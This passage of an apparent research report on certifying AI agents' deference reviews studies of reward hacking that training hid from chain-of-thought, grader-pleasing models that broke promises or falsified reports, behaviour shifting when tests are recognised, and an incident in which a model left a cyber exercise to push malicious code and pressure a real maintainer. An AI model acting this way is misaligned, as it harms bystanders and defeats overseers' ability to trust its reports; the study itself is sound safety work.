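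*AM-Bench* and *LHAW* mean different things by "constraint", so these figures do not necessarily conflict with *LHAW*, in which asking about constraints helped considerably. In that study, Opus 4.5 completed 36.7 per cent of MCP-Atlas tasks when a constraint was removed, and 40.8 percentage points more when it could ask a user. Most constraints in *LHAW* are details of what the user wants, such as whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number of orders, whereas those in *AM-Bench* are limits on what the agent may do. Agents in these experiments noticed missing preferences fairly often but hardly ever noticed missing permissions, so certifying that an agent notices missing preferences would be weak evidence that it notices missing permissions.

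Agents find it easier to seek approval when someone has told them when it is needed. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon, Spotify and Venmo. Some requests are ambiguous, some are impossible, and some require the agent to get approval before continuing. In one approval task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the agent has to check with the user if the amount doesn't match the total price. The best agents handled 60 to 68 per cent of the approval tasks correctly, which included asking every necessary question. In at least some of these tasks, the user tells the agent when to check, so the tasks partly test whether it follows instructions. That may be why the results look so much better than those for unstated rules.

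### Whether to fail a system for breaking an undisclosed rule

A developer could fairly object to using the missing-constraints condition as a pass-or-fail test, because it judges the agent by a rule that nobody gave it. All 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero for success, so the condition cannot separate a careful product from a careless one. To avoid breaking unstated rules, an agent could ask before every job whether there are any, but users would soon stop reading the question.

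Still, users do forget to state rules, and the harm is just as great when they do. The prohibited resources in *AM-Bench* include credentials and protected profiles. A new employee would probably hesitate to open a password file that the job didn't require, even if no one had forbidden it. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an agent.

A standard could deal with both points by separating general limits from local ones. It could include a short published list of default limits, such as a ban on opening credentials or reading private files unless the task requires it and someone has approved it. The test prompt would not repeat these limits, but failing a product that broke them would be fair because the developer would have known them for months. The deploying company would be responsible for stating local rules, such as a ban on deleting records during a tax audit. For those, the test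 would check whether agents obey stated rules, as the *AM-Bench* agents did in 98.7 per cent of runs with complete instructions.

The ambiguous condition is the better model for testing whether an agent asks about permission, because the agent can see that a restriction exists and that its scope is unclear. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibit secret material but describe certain profile tools as resources for the submission. An auditor can fault an agent that uses those tools without asking, because it ignored a visible ambiguity.

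### Asking often and asking when needed

A developer can raise an agent's score on incomplete requests by training it to ask more. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, show why an auditor should look at both asking rate and judgement accuracy. They tested agents on IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions. The asking rate is the share of vague instructions on which the agent asks before answering. Judgement accuracy is the share of all instructions that the agent handles correctly, by asking about the vague ones and going ahead with the complete ones.

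Two agents can ask about the same share of vague requests but differ in how often they correctly decide whether to ask. Suppose a test has 100 vague and 100 complete requests, and both agents ask about 85 of the vague ones. If the first also asks about 10 of the complete ones, it is right in 175 of 200 cases, or 87.5 per cent. If the second asks about 70 of the complete ones, it is right in only 57.5 per cent. The small model that Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained asked about 85.6 per cent of vague requests and was right in 83.95 per cent of all cases, while other methods with similar asking rates differed a good deal in accuracy.

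Even a well-timed question may not get the information the task needs. On IN3, the same model's questions recovered 67.6 per cent of the missing details, weighted by importance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore define the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks minus the expected result if it continues without asking, much like Δ in the off-switch game.

If two flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times, asking about the user's arrival deadline can help an agent choose between them. Asking which airline the user prefers can't, even though the answer reveals something about the user. A question is also useful only if the agent acts on the reply. An office agent could ask which records to delete, receive a clear answer, and then delete the ones it had already chosen, and it would still pass a test that only counted questions. Chen and colleagues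 saw milder versions of this, in which agents took in the user's answer but forgot an earlier requirement, or asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

A test can detect unnecessary questions only if it includes requests that need no clarification. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves half of its shopping tasks complete and removes details such as colour and material from the other half. ClarifyBench, which Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, mixes complete, ambiguous and impossible requests in areas such as travel booking, stock trading and file management. To make an ambiguous request, the researchers hide up to three details of a working tool call and have GPT-4o write versions of the request that omit them. A person then picks the most natural version.

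Suri and colleagues also show that an agent can reduce one error without increasing the other. Their agent works out which details the tool needs and which values are still possible. If a user asks it to call "Alex from work" and only one of two Alexes has a work number, it makes the call. When the choice is still unclear, it asks the question it expects to narrow the possibilities most, with a penalty for repeatedly asking about the same detail. Compared with other methods, it covered 7 to 39 per cent more on ambiguous tasks and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

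*AppWorld-UL*, by contrast, does not penalize unnecessary questions. Every task requires at least one question, and the agent loses credit only for required questions it fails to ask. Chen and colleagues chose this scoring to avoid penalizing reasonable questions they had not foreseen. This is sensible in research, but it means an agent could ask about everything without losing credit. When the researchers measured unnecessary questions separately, they found that fewer than half of the questions agents asked on failed tasks were required.

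A certifier could combine these designs by writing a complete and an incomplete version of each request, much like Liu and colleagues' paired tasks. It would use the complete versions to check the limit on over-asking and the incomplete ones to check the limit on under-asking. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it changes with the proportion of incomplete requests in the test.

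### Certifying the model together with its harness

The Codex model asked three times as often in one harness as in another, and other experiments also found differences between agent setups. In *AM-Bench*, agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, against 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. On *AppWorld-UL*, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6 per cent of tasks when it could write code to operate the apps and on 27.3 per cent when it had to call each function separately. The abstract of *Ask or Assume* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a harness with a separate component for detecting missing information, resolved 69.4 per cent of a set of underspecified coding tasks, significantly more than a standard single agent.

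The effect of a harness appears to depend on the model, so regulators probably could not test each harness once and each model once, then combine the results. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on tasks with gaps by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, in Ji and colleagues' experiment, asked almost as often in one harness (38.3 per cent) as in the other (44.5). Each certificate would therefore have to cover a particular model in a particular harness, with its system prompt, and five models in four harnesses would need 20 certificates. That is expensive, though an automated test makes it feasible.

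Success with complete instructions does not guarantee success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when nothing was missing, but ranked fourth and fifth when there were gaps. Results also vary between runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9 per cent of the cases with gaps, but succeeded all three times in only 11.0 per cent. *LHAW* counts the best of three attempts, which is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. But a customer gets only one attempt, so a certificate for an agent that deletes records should require every test attempt to be safe.

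### Simulated users who already know the answer

The simulated users in these experiments have a fixed answer before the agent says anything. The answer is the deleted text in *LHAW*, a written statement of intent in *ClarifyBench*, and a list of questions with their answers in *AppWorld-UL*. The agent is therefore uncertain about a hidden fact, even when it appears to be uncertain about a preference. This matches some real requests well enough, such as when an employee knows exactly which accounts to remove but gives a brief instruction that doesn't specify them.

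But the employee may not have decided which accounts to delete. If an agent asks "Shall I delete the closed accounts?", they might say yes without thinking of the ones the tax office may want to see. If it instead shows them a list of closed, duplicate and inactive accounts with the consequences of deleting each, they might keep half of them. A simulated user gives the same reply to both questions, so the test cannot reward the better one. The test can even penalise a good question, because the *AppWorld-UL* user deflects questions about anything outside its list with a phrase such as "Please decide it yourself", although a real person might have had a useful answer.

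Chen and colleagues checked 312 of their simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but not that real people would reply the same way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on retail customer-service tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. An auditor's choice of simulator could therefore determine whether an agent passes.

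The researchers also had people in four countries do a selection of the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time in simulation. The simulated customers were politer and asked more questions than the real ones. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group. The experiment measured task completion, not whether the agent asked at the right moment. Still, a certifier who relied only on simulated users could easily miss that a product serves some customers worse than others.

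Simulated users who are harder to deal with would improve these tests somewhat. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses six personas with noisy behaviour, and the ten models it covers still consistently asked too few questions. But when a user hasn't yet decided what they want, a test script can't specify which records the agent should have deleted. An auditor can check only whether the agent explained the options and what each would destroy, and whether it left the records alone until the user had chosen.

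## Experiments on whether good test behaviour reflects a real disposition

An office agent that leaves every record alone until the user has chosen may do so because it is unsure what the user wants, or because it has learned what a passing transcript looks like. Surface compliance means passing a test of deference without having the disposition the test is meant to detect. It can arise because the developer trained the agent on the same criterion the auditor measures, because the agent learned to do whatever it expects its grader to reward, or because the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Unlike emissions cheating by car makers, all three can happen without anyone intending it.

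### Training on the visible criterion

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor would want to read it. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o checked a coding model's work for reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

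Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can remove evidence of hacking from a model's written reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

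If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention had risen from 11 to 46. An auditor who only counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

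A rule about deference could have the same effect. If a standard penalises an agent for writing "I'm guessing she means closed accounts" and then deleting them, training on that criterion might produce an agent that asks which accounts she means, or one that deletes them without mentioning the guess. Scoring what happened to the database would be safer.

Penalising only a model's final output may still make its reasoning less revealing. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The model's reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for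 measuring this ability did not exist yet.

### Pleasing the grader

If a certifier rewards agents for asking when they are uncertain, and users want to be asked, an agent that tries to serve its users and one that tries to satisfy its grader will produce the same logs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

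They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour *f* and the developer's leadership wants the opposite. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. If *R*₁ is the rate at which the first copy does *f* and *R*₂ the rate for the second, the measure is

Δ_f = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

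A positive value means the model follows the grader. Putting the two authorities in conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

The main model tested was OpenAI's o3, now an old model, at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise, and Δ is calculated from those percentages.

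| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late version looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, and the columns differ only in what it had learned about the two authorities. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The model's preference for the grader on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also rose during training when averaged over 14 tests, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

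Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy was trained to please. However, on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing copy slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible, but a certifier who relied on this measure might sometimes fail a product that should have passed.

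It is also unclear how many certified products would be grader-pleasers. The o3 experiment shows only that reward-based training can produce one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that Højmark and colleagues studied, seemed to matter less. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models, so both findings may be right.

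The same method could test deference directly. One copy of the office agent would learn that certifiers reward asking and customers dislike it, and the other would learn the reverse. If each copy's rate of asking matched what it had learned about certifiers, a good score in an ordinary audit would be weak evidence of how the agent treats customers after the audit.

### Replays of an attack on a real person

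In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise against a simulated network. The model went outside that network, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. During the attack the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

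The incident concerned permission rather than preference, because the model had to judge whether the maintainer was a legitimate target. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers resumed the task from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of earlier work given to the model, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator supplied all tool results, so the replays affected nobody.

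With about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly, when the researchers asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

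An auditor should therefore not test deference by asking a system what it would do. The office agent might correctly say that it ought to check before deleting records whose status is unclear, and then, halfway through a long job, delete them without checking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this.

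An explicit prohibition worked better than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, the model attacked in three of 25 runs. This provides some support for fixed rules about destructive actions, although with so few runs the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

The reasoning in these runs raises a problem for any duty that depends on an agent noticing its own doubts, because an agent that argues away its uncertainty will never reach the threshold for asking. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such an assistant would have one too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.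 They call this motivated reasoning.

It also makes the written reasoning less useful to a monitor, even when the model hides nothing. Anthropic had a similar incident, which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged because the model's reasoning contained an excuse. In AISI's replays, 43 to 89 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

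Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
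| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to carry out the attack. A model that passes because it lacks skill may fail after its next upgrade. For the office agent, an auditor could check that the deletion tool worked in every test, to confirm that the agent had a real opportunity to go wrong.

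Developers can miss such behaviour too. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audit did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a security exercise with no permitted solution. A similar test for an office agent would be a clean-up job that it can finish only by deleting records it has no authority to delete.

### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

A model may act worse in a simulated test than it would in use if it thinks that nothing around it is real, and better if it suspects that somebody is testing its conduct. AISI measured both kinds of suspicion in the 100 exercises, and the results varied widely between models. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for the other models.

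Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether a model acts as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45 per cent of the time. The first figure may be too low, because a model can notice a test without writing it down. The question may also have prompted a suspicion that was not there before, which would inflate the second figure.

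There is fairly good evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues read transcripts and found that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. The newer Claude models suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and attacked far less. Højmark and colleagues present hand-picked transcripts in which models recognised that a choice between grader and user was a test and then sided with the user, in one case because the model expected graders to reward that. The same paper cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training carried over significantly worse to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

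The opposing evidence is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually described its surroundings as fake but still attempted delivery in nearly a third of runs. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the edits led it to answer, when asked, that the target was real. These results suggest that a model's belief about whether its world is simulated can have little influence on what it does, but they don't show the same for a belief that someone is checking its behaviour.

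Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive releases of its models, and attributes this to updated training, with some evidence in support. AISI says it cannot rule out that better recognition of tests explains the improvement. Both explanations could be true. Training and test recognition changed together between releases, so comparing them cannot separate their effects.

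A better experiment would use a single model and vary only the signs that it is in a test. An auditor could give the office agent the same ambiguous deletion request in a bare mock office with three customers called Test, and in a copy of a real company's system with years of untidy records. If the agent checked with a human much more often in the mock office, its score there would poorly predict its behaviour at work.

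Until someone does this for a given product, clean trials prove less when the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent always asks when it recognises a test, and recognition is unrelated to how hard the case is. Then only the trials it failed to recognise are evidence about ordinary use. With Mythos 5's two recognition rates, only 164 to 293 of 299 clean trials would count, and the upper bound on under-asking would rise from 1.0 per cent to as much as 1.8 per cent. If the agent recognised 90 per cent of the tests, only about 30 trials would count, and the bound would be nearly 10 per cent.

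Auditors don't need to discount failures in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's output states that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 produced such a statement while attacking a real person. An auditor should likewise treat an office agent's deletion as important evidence even if "these are probably dummy records" appears in the transcript just before it.

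### Changing a model's confidence from inside

If a model's outputs and written reasoning can both mislead, an auditor might examine the calculations inside the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave the model factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline.

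1. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which it only slightly did. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. For each group they averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes text, at the last point before it answered. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction associated with higher confidence.
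3. On 500 other questions they pushed the activations along that direction or against it, and counted how often the model declined.

Without interference, the model declined 28.2 per cent of the questions. Reducing its confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and increasing its confidence cut it to 7.0 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a transcript, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its behaviour changed as a result. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67 per cent of the effect, and changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26 per cent.

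That breakdown deserves some caution because its measure of confidence includes the probability the model gives to the fifth option, and the model declines exactly when that option is the most probable. The measure was therefore bound to explain much of the effect. The direction also came from comparing cases where the model answered with cases where it declined, so it may partly represent a general tendency to decline. The case for confidence is still reasonable, because Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence in four models before giving them an option to decline, and it predicted which questions each model would later decline. In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or the other explanations they tried.

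Even if a model's confidence controls whether it declines to answer, it may be a poor guide to when the model should decline. With its confidence pushed down, Gemma answered 33.5 per cent of the questions and got 59.2 per cent of those right. With its confidence pushed up, it answered 93 per cent and got 53.7 per cent of those right. If the pushing did not change its answers, Gemma got about 51 per cent of the additional questions right, so it had been declining questions it was almost as likely to get right as the ones it answered. The activations also contained little information about whether an answer was correct. Their best score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

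An agent could therefore defer because it is unsure, as the theory requires, and still defer at the wrong times. An auditor would have to check separately that the agent's internal signal of uncertainty causes it to defer and that the signal is accurate.

The experiment also differs greatly from office work. The researchers altered the activations of only one model, and they left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined to answer only 4 per cent of questions. Every question had a correct answer among the options and, most importantly, concerned facts. The direction that represents "I don't know which of these four people won the award" may be unrelated to any that represents "I don't know which records she means". An agent choosing among hundreds of possible actions also has no fifth option whose probability anyone can measure.

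A study of preference uncertainty could start with the paired complete and incomplete requests already in agent benchmarks. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of request, push the activations along it, and see whether the agent asks more questions. They would have to repeat this for each model, since the Gemma study gives no evidence that a direction found in one model works in another.

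### The access an auditor would need

A customer with an ordinary account could not have run any of these experiments. AISI had the models' complete written reasoning rather than a summary, and ran the models with the cyber safeguards off. Without information about the training, it still could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Højmark and colleagues needed unfinished versions of o3 and the ability to retrain them. To study coding style alone, they made 36 retrained copies at each of four stages. Kumaran and colleagues ran part of their work only on Gemma because it required reading and altering activations.

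The argument for giving auditors this access is that internal readings can sometimes reveal things that a model's text does not. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

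Developers have good reason to resist giving auditors a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone who copies the weights has the model, and each auditor's copy could be stolen. Few auditors have the skills to interpret activations, and no one has established what reading should count as a pass. Setting a pass mark could also make the readings useless as evidence. If developers trained their models to produce the right reading, the models might do so without having the disposition, much as Google's penalty removed the talk of hacking but not the hacking.

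Much of this can be settled without giving the auditor the model's weights. A developer could run the auditor's experiments on its own machines, provided that it freezes the model version before the auditor chooses the cases and gives the auditor the raw results. AISI and Anthropic made a similar arrangement for the incident transcripts, in which a few researchers at each organisation could read them unredacted and a larger group saw redacted copies. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

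For an office agent, knowing how the developer trained it would probably be more useful to an auditor than access to its activations, and far cheaper. The auditor would want to know whether training rewarded the behaviour in the certification test, whether any penalty affected the agent's written reasoning, and which test cases the developer had seen. Readings of the activations seem more useful for deciding where to test harder than for deciding which agents pass. If they suggested that the agent recognised the mock customer database as a test, the auditor could set those results aside and build a more realistic test.

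## What happens when deployed systems hand decisions to people

Even a realistic simulated office for testing an agent does not include the people who will answer its questions once it is deployed. Most of the evidence about these people comes from coding agents, because programmers adopted agents early and the companies that sell coding agents keep detailed logs.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

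The main study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

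Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, and the table lists the five most common. The last column, which is not Anthropic's, roughly matches each reason to a kind of doubt.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops (%) | Kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | Preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Fact |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | Preference |
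| To request missing credentials or access | 12 | Permission |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | Permission |

On this reading, nearly half the stops were about what the user wanted. Some of these stops may reflect the product's design more than the model's behavior, because Claude Code has a planning mode that presents proposals for approval.

People supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. But experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

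Anthropic could examine only individual actions in products that other companies build on its models, and it sampled 998,481 of them. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, so requiring systems to ask before taking irreversible actions would produce few requests.

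OpenAI has published a smaller set of figures for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it needs no permission. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Instead, a second model reviewed them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in three, so the approval setting changed the number of requests to the user from 720 to three.

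### What people do with the requests

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user would also approve most of them. But many users have stopped reading the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

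Programmers describe similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which combines 18 interviews with a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them, and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. However, 76.6 per cent said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the ones a regulator would care about most.

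Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever that script contains.

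People seem to engage more when a question concerns their goals. Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans it presents, partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, permission prompts may be a poor guide to how people would treat clarification requests. An employee can approve "Delete 412 records?" without thinking, but has to choose an answer to "Closed accounts only, or inactive customers too?"

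### How many errors reviewers catch

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions too readily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that researchers documented it in aviation long before language models existed, and that a reviewer's workload and surroundings affect it. Approval rates can't measure it because they don't show how many requests deserved a refusal. To measure it, a researcher has to plant requests that a careful person would refuse.

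Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. The testers were also working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real project.

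Reviewers performed much better in other studies. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by buying an airport lounge pass. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared approval screen designs.

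| Study | Reviewers | Requests to refuse | Share they refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6 |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 67 |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8 |

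Reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest, perhaps because someone who has seen only harmless requests has little reason to expect a dangerous one. But the studies differ in their participants and tasks, which may also explain some of the gap. Bad requests are rare in ordinary office work, so Anthropic's study is closest to it in that respect. Participants in Yan's study approved the assistant's unrequested call to the airport 88 per cent of the time, but that figure calls for caution because many of them may simply have liked the idea.

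Anthropic published its experiment to justify replacing most prompts with a second model that reviews each action. This model blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The developer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still miss 11 per cent.

An automated check cannot replace deference, however, because no person makes the decision. It may also perform worst on the questions that deference is meant to settle. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user intended, and the check allowed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

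### Whether people can do what oversight policies assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies assume people can reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, when the vast majority of research suggests they cannot. Green also argues that these policies make algorithms seem safe to adopt and reduce the accountability of the vendors and officials responsible for them. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command. If that had happened in an office, the vendor could have pointed out that the customer had approved the command.

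Some financial regulators have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think retaining overall accountability is more important than keeping a human in the loop.

The problem may also grow with use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. An employee who has not cleaned up a customer database for two years may no longer know which records matter. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training on user feedback could reinforce poor oversight. If a user approves a hundred actions because they are tired, an agent that learns from those approvals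 might treat them as the user's preferences. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference.

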